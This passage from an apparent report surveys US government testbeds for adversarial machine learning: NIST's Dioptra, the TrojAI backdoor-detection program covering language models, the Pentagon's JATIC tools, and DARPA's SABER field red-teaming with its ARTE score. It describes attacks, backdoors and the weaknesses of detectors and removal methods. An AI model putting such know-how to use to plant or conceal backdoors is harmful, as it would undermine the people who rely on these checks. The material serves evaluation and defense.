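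### From a list of attacks to a testbed

In 2019, NIST published a draft taxonomy that sorted attacks on machine learning into three main categories: evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker reverse-engineers a model to learn about its training data or to copy it. The 2025 edition has the same three categories for predictive models, though NIST now also calls the third one privacy attacks.

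NIST built Dioptra, first called the Securing AI Testbed, at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where the agency works with companies. The testbed is meant to help people find out which attacks would do the most damage to a particular model, which a taxonomy can't show. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner et al., 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap in different datasets, models, attacks and defenses.

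NIST built Dioptra mainly because the number of possible combinations of attacks, defenses, models and datasets grows quickly, according to *Motivation*, part of the software's current documentation. For example, five attacks, six defenses, four models and three datasets make 360 tests. If each took 23 minutes on a graphics processor, as IBM's PGD attack on 1,000 aerial photographs did, the full set would take almost six days. One more defense would add 60 tests. Researchers therefore tend to test a defense under a narrow range of conditions, and the results provide little evidence of how it would perform against other attacks or on other models.

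Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, presented the first version of Dioptra to a federal advisory board in July 2022. According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*, NIST recommended that users first state their assumptions about the threat and about how they will deploy the model, then pick the relevant attacks, run experiments and choose metrics for the biggest risks. Users have to make these decisions themselves, and NIST suggested they also consider whether the product needs machine learning at all.

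Dioptra remained an early test version until NIST announced the full release on July 26, 2024. A spokesperson told SC Media that the main additions were a web interface, user accounts and a record of where every element of an experiment came from. The release came 270 days after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required NIST to help with testing models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this seems to have had little effect on Dioptra, which NIST had started more than two years before the order and continued to update after the revocation.

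Of the 15 people NIST credits with the software, 11 worked at MITRE, which also supplied GARD's datasets.

### How Dioptra runs a test

Dioptra breaks a test into small pieces of code that users can recombine. It has its own names for the parts:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Task | A Python function that does one job, such as loading a model |
| Plugin | A folder of Python files that contain tasks |
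| Entrypoint | A workflow made up of tasks, with the settings a user can change |
| Experiment | A group of related entrypoints |
| Job | One run of an entrypoint |
| Queue | A waiting list of jobs |
| Worker | A program that takes jobs from a queue and runs them |

A programmer can turn an ordinary Python function into a task by adding one line above it, according to NIST's *Plugins*. Plugins can use existing Python packages, so a task can call an attack from ART.

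NIST's *Running Hello World* walks new users through the smallest possible example:

1. Create a queue for jobs that need TensorFlow and an ordinary processor.
2. Create a plugin that contains one task, `hello_world`.
3. Create an entrypoint, attach the queue to it and select the plugin.
4. Describe the workflow in YAML, a plain text format for structured lists.
5. Click a button to check that the inputs are valid, then save the entrypoint.
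6. Add the entrypoint to an experiment and run it as a job.

The YAML for step 4 is only two lines long:

```
hello_world_step:
   task: hello_world
```

The first line names the step, and the second selects the task. Users can do all this in a web browser, but creating and running experiments from their own programs is more practical for hundreds of tests.

Hello World only confirms that the installation works. A robustness test needs more tasks. IBM didn't use Dioptra for its PGD test on aerial photographs, but the same test could be an entrypoint with five tasks:

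| Task | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Load data | Dataset, number of images | Images and correct labels |
| Load model | Model file | Model |
| Attack | Model, images, correct labels, budget, step size, iterations | Attacked images |
| Predict | Model, attacked images | Predicted labels |
| Score | Predicted labels, correct labels | Accuracy |

With IBM's figures, the last task would record an accuracy of 46.4%, and a second entrypoint without the attack would record 81.39%. To test IBM's larger classifier, the tester would change only the model file and run another job.

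### Typed inputs and snapshots

Every input and output of a task has a type, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a user-defined type. According to NIST's *Dioptra Components*, the software uses these types to check that the parts of a workflow fit together. If a tester connects the model to the input meant for attacked images, the check can catch the mistake before the job uses any computing time. The check also makes it easier to combine plugins from different people.

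Types can't catch every mistake. ART's default budget of 0.3, for example, is a valid number even when it is far too large or too small for the images' pixel scale. A team could define separate types for images on different scales, but only if it already knew about the problem.

Dioptra's most useful feature is probably its record-keeping. It automatically takes snapshots of an experiment's components and keeps the full history of experiments and their inputs, according to NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*. If someone later improves an attack plugin, the team can still see which version produced an older score.

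Dioptra would have helped with the gaps in IBM's results. It would have stored the missing perturbation size as a job input, and IBM could have compared snapshots of its two longer runs to find out why benign accuracy fell between them.

Even with a complete record, a rerun may not produce the same score, because missing random seeds and differences between processors can change results in Dioptra, as they can in Armory.

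### Dioptra compared with Armory

Both testbeds let users swap models, attacks and defenses, but they leave different things to the user:

| | Armory | Dioptra |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios | Supplied for images, video, sound and poisoning | Demonstrations and tutorials, but users design their own tests |
| Data | Supplied files with checksums and standard preparation | Users add their own |
| Attacks and defenses | Code in ART's format | Any Python code in a plugin |
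| Description of a test | One configuration file | A YAML workflow, plus its settings and plugins |
| Record of a run | The scores and a copy of the configuration | The history of the experiment, with snapshots of its components |
| Way of working | Commands on the tester's computer | A web interface or program, with accounts for several users |

Armory is better for comparing defenses from different teams, because teams that run the same scenario use the same images and metrics, and mostly the same software. Two teams that test their defenses in Dioptra may share only the software that stored the results. To compare their defenses, they would first have to agree on a dataset, a threat model and an attack, which is most of the work in designing a scenario.

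Dioptra is better for an organization that tests many models over several years and needs to know later how it got each score. Such an organization usually also wants to use its own data. For example, a company that inspects power lines with drones would learn little from Armory's simulated city streets, but it could build a test in Dioptra from its own photographs.

Someone could also turn an Armory scenario into Dioptra plugins, which would combine a fixed test with a better record of each run. This would take some work because Armory's scenarios have their own code for loading data and calculating metrics.

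Each snapshot also belongs to one installation of Dioptra, which may be on a private network. An outsider can check a published score only if the tester is willing to share the plugins, the data and the model.

Neither testbed solves the problem of adaptive attacks. A team could run all 360 combinations in the earlier example without trying an adaptive attack, and its robustness scores could be far too high even if carefully recorded.

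### Releases and users since 2024

NIST has made Dioptra easier to install since the full release. According to NIST's *Dioptra* download page, users of version 1.0.1 had to build the containers that hold the software. NIST supplies ready-made containers for version 1.1.0, including PyTorch and TensorFlow workers, each available for an ordinary processor or a graphics processor. Like Armory's ready-made containers, these remove one source of variation.

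Dioptra still lacks access controls. NIST wrote in July 2024 that they were "coming soon" and used the same words for version 1.1.0. Dioptra has user accounts, but a test center that handles secret models from competing suppliers would probably want a separate installation for each supplier.

NIST says Dioptra is intended for developers testing their own models, buyers checking a model during acquisition, auditors, researchers, competition organizers and "red teams" hired to attack a system. It doesn't name any organization that has used Dioptra for these purposes. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media in 2024 that user feedback had helped shape the software, so it had users, but it is unclear how many there were or what they tested. Without published results, it is hard to know whether Dioptra's records are good enough for an outsider to repeat a test.

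Dioptra may also be falling behind the threats it was built to measure. NIST designed it for attacks on image classifiers, which are still the main example in its documentation. NCCoE, the cybersecurity center, said early on that qualities other than security would be easy to add, and NIST now describes Dioptra as a way to assess whether AI is trustworthy, including whether it is fair and protects privacy. But users have to write or find the plugins for such tests.

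On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy, which shifts its focus to attacks on AI agents and defenses against those attacks. Agents use tools to carry out tasks instead of only labeling inputs. The public can comment on the draft until December 18. Dioptra's design is flexible enough for agents, because a Dioptra task can call a language model as easily as an image classifier. But attacks on agents often take many steps and involve websites, files and other software, and a tester would have to build that whole environment before Dioptra could record anything useful.

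### TrojAI: searching hidden models for backdoors

TrojAI had a narrower aim than Dioptra. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the program in February 2019, the same month as GARD, and started it in 2020. In its threat model, an organization gets a finished model from an outside supplier and can't inspect the training process. Research teams had to build software that examined such a model and estimated the probability that it contained a backdoor, which the program called a trojan.

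NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models ranged from tiny networks that detect malicious software to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For most rounds, NIST published one set of models for training detectors and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden.

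A submission worked as follows:

1. The team put its detector and all the software it needed into one container file, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive.
2. NIST's server, which looked for new files about every ten minutes, copied the container to a virtual machine with no network access.
3. The detector examined each hidden model and gave a probability that it had a backdoor.
4. The server calculated the scores and posted them on a public leaderboard.

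NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a model is clean, a detector that gives it a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance gets 6.9, although both are wrong. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding backdoors. NIST later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher probability of having a backdoor than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

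The best method was arguably trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights, was faster but worked less well on large models. Both gave false alarms, partly because clean models can learn shortcuts that behave much like backdoors.

Detectors that scored very well did not always do so on slightly different models. In one language model round, the top four detectors all had a perfect AUC of 1, but NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

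Removing backdoors was harder than finding them. NIST scored removal by multiplying the share of the attack's success that a method eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary performance that it kept. If a backdoor's success rate falls from 100% to 40% and accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. On a leaderboard for language models in late 2024, the best team scored 0.52 and NIST's own example code scored 0.45. The two scores may have been so close because clean models are scored only on the performance they keep, so a method that does nothing gets full marks on them. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure it is gone.

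### What hidden test data prevents, and what it costs

With an open testbed, a team can see which test examples its method gets wrong and adjust the method until it gets them right, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Hiding the test data makes this much harder. TrojAI's server also prevented teams from examining the models by hand, which mattered because IARPA wanted software that works without an expert.

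The scores still leak some information. A detector that guesses at random on 100 hidden models, the number in the first round, will be right about 50% of the time. But teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, or about 60 times in 30 days, and the best of 60 random detectors would typically be right about 62% of the time by luck. This is why NIST also kept the holdout set. That detector would fall back to about 50% on models that had played no part in choosing it.

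Teams can still specialize in the type of test even when the data is hidden. When the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, many did well only on the round they were built for. But one team's detectors generalized better with each round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of models by then.

Hiding the test images would not have made up for weak attacks in evaluations of defenses against evasion. Thermometer encoding, for example, would probably have kept its misleading 80% accuracy on hidden images if the evaluators had used its inventors' weak attack. Evaluators running a sealed server could design an adaptive attack for each submitted defense, but they would have to read the submission closely instead of running it automatically. Hidden data suited TrojAI better because the attacker had already planted the backdoors in the hidden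 models.

With a sealed test, outsiders have to trust the evaluators. If the test has a wrong label or an unrealistic attack, only the people who run it are likely to notice, whereas anyone with Armory's code could have spotted the poisoning scenario that used an untrained model. Outsiders also can't recalculate the scores with a different metric, or find out which models a detector missed and why.

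TrojAI's evaluators found and published the problem with unreliable backdoors themselves. But they had also chosen the 95% threshold that made the original test easier, and outside researchers could not have used the hidden data to measure its effect. The evaluators admit that they attracted fewer outside researchers than they had hoped. Teams had to package their software to run unattended on someone else's computer, and each round of debugging could be slow.

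Publishing the data afterward recovers some of the lost scrutiny. NIST released a test set from the eighth round in January 2022 (*Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, 2022). In 2025, it added 28,235 leftover models that had not met its standards or were extras, and warned that they might be poorly trained. None came from the language model rounds, so anyone who wanted to repeat the check on unreliable backdoors would have to train new models. Once a test set is public, NIST also needs a new one for future tests, which is expensive when each example is an entire language model.

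### NIST's 2026 evaluation platform

In July 2026, NIST launched its newest platform, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which again tests models on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Some participants supply a dataset and a task, and others supply models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty, which Armory's results lacked.

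AITE is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests and one example model:

| Test | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 |
| Checking variations in human DNA | 10,000 |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 |

None of these measures robustness to attacks. A model could do very well on the public safety images and still fail when someone holds up an adversarial patch. NIST plans to grow the platform to hundreds of tests, and a partner could in principle supply a set of attacked images. Those would be transfer attacks at best, because whoever made the images wouldn't have had access to the models.

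AITE probably doesn't use Dioptra. Different parts of NIST run the two, and NIST's road map, overview and *FAQs* don't mention Dioptra. Although NIST lists evaluations and competitions among Dioptra's intended uses, Dioptra lacks access controls, which would be a serious drawback for a service that promises to protect other people's data and models. According to the *FAQs*, NIST treats both as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't classified.

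Companies may still hesitate to hand over their most valuable models. A "double-blind" test could address this concern by hiding the test data from the company and the model from the tester. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had run a pilot of this kind using cryptographically secure computing environments. The method would suit tests of ordinary accuracy but would be harder to use for adversarial robustness, since a tester who can't see a model can't run a white-box attack on it unless the attack runs inside the secure environment.

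## The hand-over to the Pentagon's AI office (2022–2026)

Before GARD ended, its test software gained a second sponsor, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon set up CDAO in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI, and the office soon began collecting tools for testing AI models. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022), a set of slides by CDAO's head of testing, listed Armory in August 2022 as one of four tools the office already had.

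DARPA confirmed the transfer 19 months later, in March 2024, when Matt Turek, deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, said that CDAO had received some of GARD's tools and could customize them for military use. Turek called CDAO a natural partner because it could spread the tools across the whole department, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 but requested no money for it for fiscal 2025.

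Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" but did not say which tools CDAO had received. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* lists 11 tools, including Armory and ART. It lists none of the defenses, such as Segment and Complete, that GARD's research teams developed. As far as the public record shows, CDAO got tools for testing models and the stock defenses in ART, but not the new defenses that were GARD's main goal.

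### JATIC and the case for shared tools

The 11 tools belong to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), CDAO's program of shared software for testing AI models. CDAO had surveyed military AI programs and found that each was paying for its own test tools but wanted department-wide ones. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a contractor's account, likewise describes programs building tools separately, with little assurance that the tools were mature or would work together. CDAO also found that many testers knew little about AI, that tools were hard to move between computing environments, and that few tools reproduced realistic operating conditions.

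In November 2022, CDAO asked companies for prototypes that could test image classifiers and object detectors. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) lists language processing, systems integration, human-machine evaluation and performance monitoring as out of scope.

CDAO divides AI testing into four kinds: tests of the model alone, of the model inside a larger system, of the system with its human users, and of the whole on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. JATIC covers only the first. CDAO reasoned that a tool for testing models can serve many missions, whereas the later kinds require knowledge of a particular system. That is sensible, but it means JATIC's tools are little help with operational testing.

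CDAO wanted testers with no AI expertise to get 80% to 90% of the way to a good test. For organizations without their own computing setup, it also offered RAVEN, a package of open-source software for running tests and storing the results.

Keeping research software usable is expensive, even when the software is free. Kitware, for example, received $2.2 million for one year of further work on two of the tools, one of which came from another DARPA program.

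### MAITE: one interface for many tools

JATIC's tools come from several developers, so CDAO needed a way to connect them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* describes the solution, a set of shared definitions called MAITE. A tester with five detectors and four test tools may otherwise need 20 pieces of connecting code, one for each pair. With MAITE, each detector and tool needs at most one wrapper, so the tester needs no more than nine.

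MAITE defines five kinds of component:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies single examples, each with an input, the correct answer and extra information |
| DataLoader | Supplies examples in batches |
| Augmentation | Takes a batch, changes it and returns it |
| Model | Takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions |
| Metric | Compares predictions with the correct answers |

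Software qualifies as a Model if it has functions with the right names, inputs and outputs, whether or not it is built on MAITE's code. A separate program called a type checker can verify the match before anyone runs a test.

An adversarial attack fits this scheme as an Augmentation, since it takes images and returns altered ones. A complete test is then a single command:

```
evaluate(model=detector, dataset=images, metric=score, augmentation=attack)
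```

To test how blur affects the same detector, the tester replaces only the `attack` component with one that blurs images.

MAITE's type checks, like Dioptra's, miss some errors, such as a dataset that supplies the wrong answers in the right format. MAITE also has no standard for assembling a whole test and no central record of what a tester ran, although its developers want it to make tests reproducible. Armory's configuration files and Dioptra's snapshots are both better for reproducibility.

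The interface also kept changing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Changelog* shows that the software began in May 2023 as jatic-toolbox, became MAITE that December, and broke compatibility with earlier versions in March 2024. IBM had to adapt its JATIC tool to three versions of MAITE released within eight months, according to Safety's *Heart-library*, a copy of IBM's update notes. For the first of the three, IBM reworked the core of its library and every example. Such changes are normal in young software, but they make it harder for a test office to compare this year's scores with last year's.

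### Two successors: armory-library and HEART

Two Six rewrote Armory as armory-library, a plain Python package. The developers first called it Charmory, a temporary name for the tool that would replace Armory in JATIC, according to PyPI's *charmory* page. DARPA's GARD contract and an Army contract for JATIC both paid for the work, according to the copy of the project's front page on Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* page.

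Armory-library tests a model in three stages: on ordinary data, on attacked data, and on attacked data with a defense in place. The attacks still come from ART. These stages provide three of the four measurements used for GARD's main scores, and users can get the fourth by adding a baseline defense.

IBM contributed HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a subset of ART selected for Pentagon testers, with MAITE's interface on top. IBM sorted the methods by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they are white-box or black-box. It also added a point-and-click application for people who write little code. The smaller selection helps newcomers, who could easily get lost in ART's full range of attacks.

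### A drone test from loading to report

IBM's main example for new users, the *DoD Tutorial* ("DoD" here stands for "drone object detection"), follows a fictional Pentagon tester who has to check an object detector for drones. The tutorial includes the code and results, so readers can see exactly what such a test measures.

1. **Load the images.** The code takes five photographs of streets from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and resizes them to 800 by 800 pixels.
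2. **Load the model.** HEART wraps a ready-made detector, DETR, in MAITE's interface. This detector recognizes everyday objects, from trucks to toothbrushes.
3. **Check the model.** The tester calculates the detector's mAP on the untouched images.
4. **Attack it.** PGD alters the images, and MAITE's `evaluate` command recalculates mAP.
5. **Defend it.** The tester adds JPEG compression and runs the test again.
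6. **Report.** The example ends with mAP scores and pictures of the detections. A JATIC user could then turn the results into slides with Gradient, a tool from MORSE Corp that generates standard PowerPoint reports.

The detector scored a perfect 1 on the untouched images, but the test uses no human labels. The code runs the detector once, treats the detections with more than 90% confidence as the correct answers, then runs the same detector on the same images and compares the two sets. IBM presents the score as confirmation that the detector works properly, but a detector that mistook every truck for a boat would also have scored 1.

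The printed results suggest that this detector was making mistakes before any attack. The classes it listed for these five street scenes include skis, a snowboard and a cell phone, though it may have reported them with low confidence.

The attack was weak. IBM set a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the usual 8/255, but allowed only one step of 0.01. No pixel could change by more than a third of the budget, and the attack could not correct its direction. mAP still fell to 0.085. IBM reports that the detector found a nonexistent person in one image, and in another missed many objects and labeled trucks as snowboards. Although the test used only five images, such a large drop from such a small change is good evidence that the detector is fragile.

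The evidence for the defense is much worse. With compression, mAP was 0.274, and IBM concludes that the defended model is better. However, the published code changes the answer key between the two tests. After the attack, it runs the undefended detector on the attacked images to draw pictures, and saves the results under the same name as the original detections. The next test takes its correct answers from there. If IBM ran the code in the published order, the scores mean the following:

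| Detector | Images | "Correct" answers | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Untouched | Its own output on untouched images | 1.00 |
| Undefended | Attacked | Its own output on untouched images | 0.085 |
| With compression | Attacked | The undefended detector's output on attacked images | 0.274 |

The last score then measures how closely the defended detector's output matches the undefended one's mistakes, so a defense that completely undid the attack would probably score badly. Putting the three numbers into GARD's formula gives a DFOM of 0.21, which would be meaningless. IBM's pictures show false objects disappearing and missed ones being detected again, but the text describes only two images.

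The attack also did not account for the defense. IBM acknowledges that the tester should ideally attack the defended model but says missing gradients prevented this, as they had in Armory's baseline tests.

IBM then introduces what it calls an adaptive attack, a round patch in the corner of one image, on the theory that compression cannot remove a strong local pattern. The idea is reasonable, but the code builds the patch against the undefended detector. It then draws the boxes that this detector had found in the image without the patch, so the resulting picture can't show what the patch did.

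All this code satisfies MAITE's definitions, and the scores look plausible. An expert would notice the problems by reading the code, but CDAO designed JATIC for non-expert testers. They would do better with an example that used the same human labels throughout and attacked the defended model. The report should also give the number of images, the attack's settings and the source of the labels.

### What the transfer left behind

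The successors are easier to install than Armory and easier to combine with other tools, but they cover less:

| | Original Armory | armory-library | HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Evasion and poisoning | Evasion, with poisoning planned | Evasion attacks such as PGD and patches |
| Data | Images, video, sound, radar | Mainly images | Images only |
| Tests supplied | Full scenarios with a threat model | Example notebooks | Tutorials and example notebooks |
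| Source of data | Supplied files with checksums | Public collections or the user's own | Public collections or the user's own |
| Software | Container with most libraries included | Python package | Python package |
| Record of a run | Scores and a copy of the configuration | All settings and scores, in a tracking program | Scores with descriptive metadata |

The poisoning scenarios are the most serious loss, because backdoors are a particular risk for anyone who buys a finished model. ART still has poisoning attacks, but a tester would have to rebuild the scenarios around them.

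JATIC dropped sound, radar and video because it decided to start with still images. IBM notes that PGD handles video in ART but not in HEART. A drone films continuously, and a patch that fools a detector in one frame may fail in the next, so a test on single images can overstate or understate how well a patch works.

The tests also became less realistic. GARD's CARLA scenarios fitted each patch to the angle and lighting of the scene. HEART's example pastes its patch flat into a corner, with rotation and distortion turned off. A skilled user could change those settings, but as written the test provides little evidence about whether an enemy could paint something similar on a roof.

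Armory-library is also less strict about software versions. It requires ART 1.15.1 but accepts any version of many other libraries, so two installations made a year apart may differ. Its automatic log of settings and scores partly makes up for this.

The loss of fixed scenarios is harder to judge. Pentagon testers need to use their own images anyway, but as with Dioptra, two offices can't compare scores unless they first agree on a test.

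Anyone who needs the missing features can still download the original Armory, but Two Six archived the code in 2024, when GARD ended, and announced that there would be no further development. Armory's last listed release, 0.19.2, fixed an error in the poisoning scenarios, according to Ecosyste.ms. Without maintenance, the poisoning tests will become harder to run as the libraries they depend on change.

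### JATIC and CDAO in 2025 and 2026

Releases of armory-library stopped almost as soon as GARD ended. piwheels' *armory-library* (2023) lists 12 releases, from August 2, 2023 to June 26, 2024. DepScope's *armory-library* still listed the June 2024 version as the latest in spring 2026, so no release had included the promised poisoning attacks by then. The package had 61 public downloads in one month, compared with tens of thousands for ART. That figure may understate military use, because CDAO also distributes JATIC's tools through a server for government users.

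HEART lasted longer. Its version 0.5.0 supports a version of MAITE from November 2024, and IBM has since published documentation for version 0.7.0.

MAITE itself is better maintained. piwheels' *maite* lists five releases between April and December 2025, the last being 0.9.1 on December 18. Kitware has updated one of its tools for the next version, 0.9.2, according to its *0.8.1* release notes, and a companion package of datasets had a new release on March 9, 2026. *Testing and Evaluation*, on CDAO's website, still recommended JATIC to military AI programs in 2026. JATIC has therefore continued after GARD ended, but the parts that deal with deliberate attacks have had less attention than the interface.

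CDAO originally reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, but on August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Analysts described this as "an effective demotion" in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Jack Shanahan, who led the office's predecessor, said the move signaled to the military that AI was not a priority. Supporters argued that it would bring research and deployment closer together.

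CDAO had presented JATIC as a bridge between research organizations and the offices that buy equipment for the military services. The change puts CDAO on the research side, which could make it easier to pick up new tools from researchers but gives CDAO less authority to get buyers to use them.

Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had freed CDAO from running its own business office and let it concentrate on delivering AI to troops. Its main task is now the seven "pace-setting projects" in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. One, Ender's Foundry, concerns simulation and testing, but none is mainly about resistance to attack.

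The projects also leave less time for testing. CDAO's *Organization* describes Swarm Forge, a drone project with US Special Operations Command, as taking new capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. Other projects involve chatbots and AI agents, which JATIC's image tools cannot test. GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service, has reached a million users.

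## Field exercises and language models: government testing after GARD (2025–2026)

CDAO's shared tools test a model by itself, usually on stored images. In March 2025, DARPA invited companies to join a program that would attack whole military vehicles and drones in the field, which GARD's rules had excluded. DARPA described the plan in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). SABER does not cover language models, but NIST has tested how easily attackers can manipulate them.

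### Why DARPA wanted field tests

DARPA started SABER because nobody knew how well published attacks would work in battle. Most researchers had tested them in controlled settings, with full access to the model and control over its inputs. They seldom asked how an enemy would get the model's weights or put an altered input in front of a sensor. Many also used single images, whereas a camera on a moving vehicle records a patch from changing distances and angles, in varying light and weather.

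Intel's GARD-funded work on simulated patches had already shown that realistic conditions can defeat an attack, but that an attacker can adapt to those conditions.

In the solicitation, DARPA treated laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks could work in practice. This is reasonable for a single attack on a single model, but less so for a whole system, because a real attacker can look for the weakest point. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer managing SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that trains the model.

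The Pentagon also had no established way to test for these weaknesses. Its six-stage process for testing cybersecurity ends with a full adversarial assessment, but Bastian (2025), in slides for bidders, listed rough AI counterparts for only the first three stages. He also wrote that the Pentagon lacked suitable tools, test grounds, attack procedures and rules for certifying AI red teams, the groups that play the enemy in a test. The slide on these gaps links to ART, apparently as an example of existing tools that fall short. If so, DARPA did not think the library it had paid IBM to extend was enough for field tests.

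### Two exercises in 24 months

On SABER's red team, companies develop attack techniques, and one of the companies combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other research teams provide vehicles and drones they have already developed.

The schedule has four months of preparation, two exercises of nine months each and two months to wrap up. Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for measuring later progress.

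| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, radar, lidar (laser ranging) | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | Free in three dimensions |
| Red team's goal | Reduce average speed | Make missions fail |
| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |

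The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, DARPA's program on fast off-road driving. One bidder assumed this in a question in DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA's answer did not correct it. According to DARPA, RACER held its eighth and final experiment at the Army's Fort Irwin training center in California. DVIDS (2026), the military's media service, reported in January that RACER's software can drive any vehicle with suitable sensors. A weakness SABER finds in that software could therefore affect several kinds of vehicle.

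The solicitation gives the red team no advance access to the system, such as passwords, model weights or a backdoor planted in a sensor. This makes poisoning much harder than in Armory, where the training data already contains poisoned examples when the test begins. SABER's red team has to get poisoned examples into the training data itself, and DARPA does not guarantee that the system's developers will train on them.

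DARPA softened the rule in its answers to bidders. It plans to test several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attacker can't query the model. The red team will also get some general information about each system. If DARPA runs the same attack at each level, it could measure how much the usual white-box tests exaggerate the danger. For example, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed only when the attacker has the model's weights, and otherwise does nothing, would be a much smaller threat than laboratory tests suggest, as long as the weights stay secret.

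The attacks have to work through the AI. The red team may break into a computer to steal the model's weights or change its sensor data, but it may not take over the steering directly. So SABER covers some of the ordinary hacking that GARD left out, though a vehicle could do well in both exercises and still be easy to hijack by other means.

DARPA also plans to study how attacks affect the decisions of a human supervising the system, and whether stealthy attacks work better than obvious ones. GARD's main scores did not measure either.

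### How ARTE scores an attack

DARPA scores the red team with the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

- P is the share of the system's performance that remains under attack. If a vehicle averages 20 mph normally and 10 mph under attack, P is 0.5.
- T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of the attack, also from 0 to 1.
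- θP, θT and θC are weights for the importance of each factor. They add up to 1, according to Bastian.

Lower values of all three factors are better for the red team, so a more effective attack has a higher ARTE. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that takes the maximum time, costs the maximum amount and does no damage.

DARPA did not specify how much weight performance, time and cost would each get, and the weights may differ between the two exercises. This table compares three cases under two possible sets of weights. The first gives 0.5 to performance and 0.25 each to time and cost, and the second gives 0.8 to performance and 0.1 each to time and cost.

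| | P | T and C | ARTE, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | ARTE, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate attack, fairly quick and cheap | 0.5 | 0.4 each | 1 / 0.45 = 2.2 | 1 / 0.48 = 2.1 |
| Stronger attack, slow and expensive | 0.3 | 0.8 each | 1 / 0.55 = 1.8 | 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 |
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 1 / 0.50 = 2.0 | 1 / 0.80 = 1.3 |

With the first set of weights, the moderate attack ranks above the stronger one. This ranking is defensible because an enemy with many vehicles to stop may prefer a method it can use quickly and often, and an attack that costs more than the vehicle is not much of a threat.

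But with the same weights, a red team that does nothing also outscores the stronger attack. It has no effect on performance but spends no time or money, so it scores 2.0, while a team that cuts the vehicle's speed by 70% scores 1.8. The second set of weights fixes this and also reverses the order of the two attacks. DARPA therefore needs to choose the weights carefully, preferably before it sees the results.

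The red team's targets are to raise ARTE above the baseline by 10% by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth. If the moderate attack is the baseline and the first set of weights is used, a 40% increase raises the score from 2.2 to 3.1. The red team could achieve this by reducing P from 0.5 to 0.24 with T and C unchanged, or by leaving P at 0.5 and reducing both T and C from 0.4 to 0.14. In the second case, it would meet the target without doing any more damage to the vehicle, but it would show that an enemy could do the same damage much more easily.

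As with GARD's DIBD score, these targets are easier to meet if the baseline is weak. GARD kept the people who built defenses apart from those who evaluated them, whereas SABER's government team designs the exercises, carries out the attacks, including the baseline ones, and evaluates the results. This is practical for a short program, but it means the red team helps set the standard for measuring its own progress.

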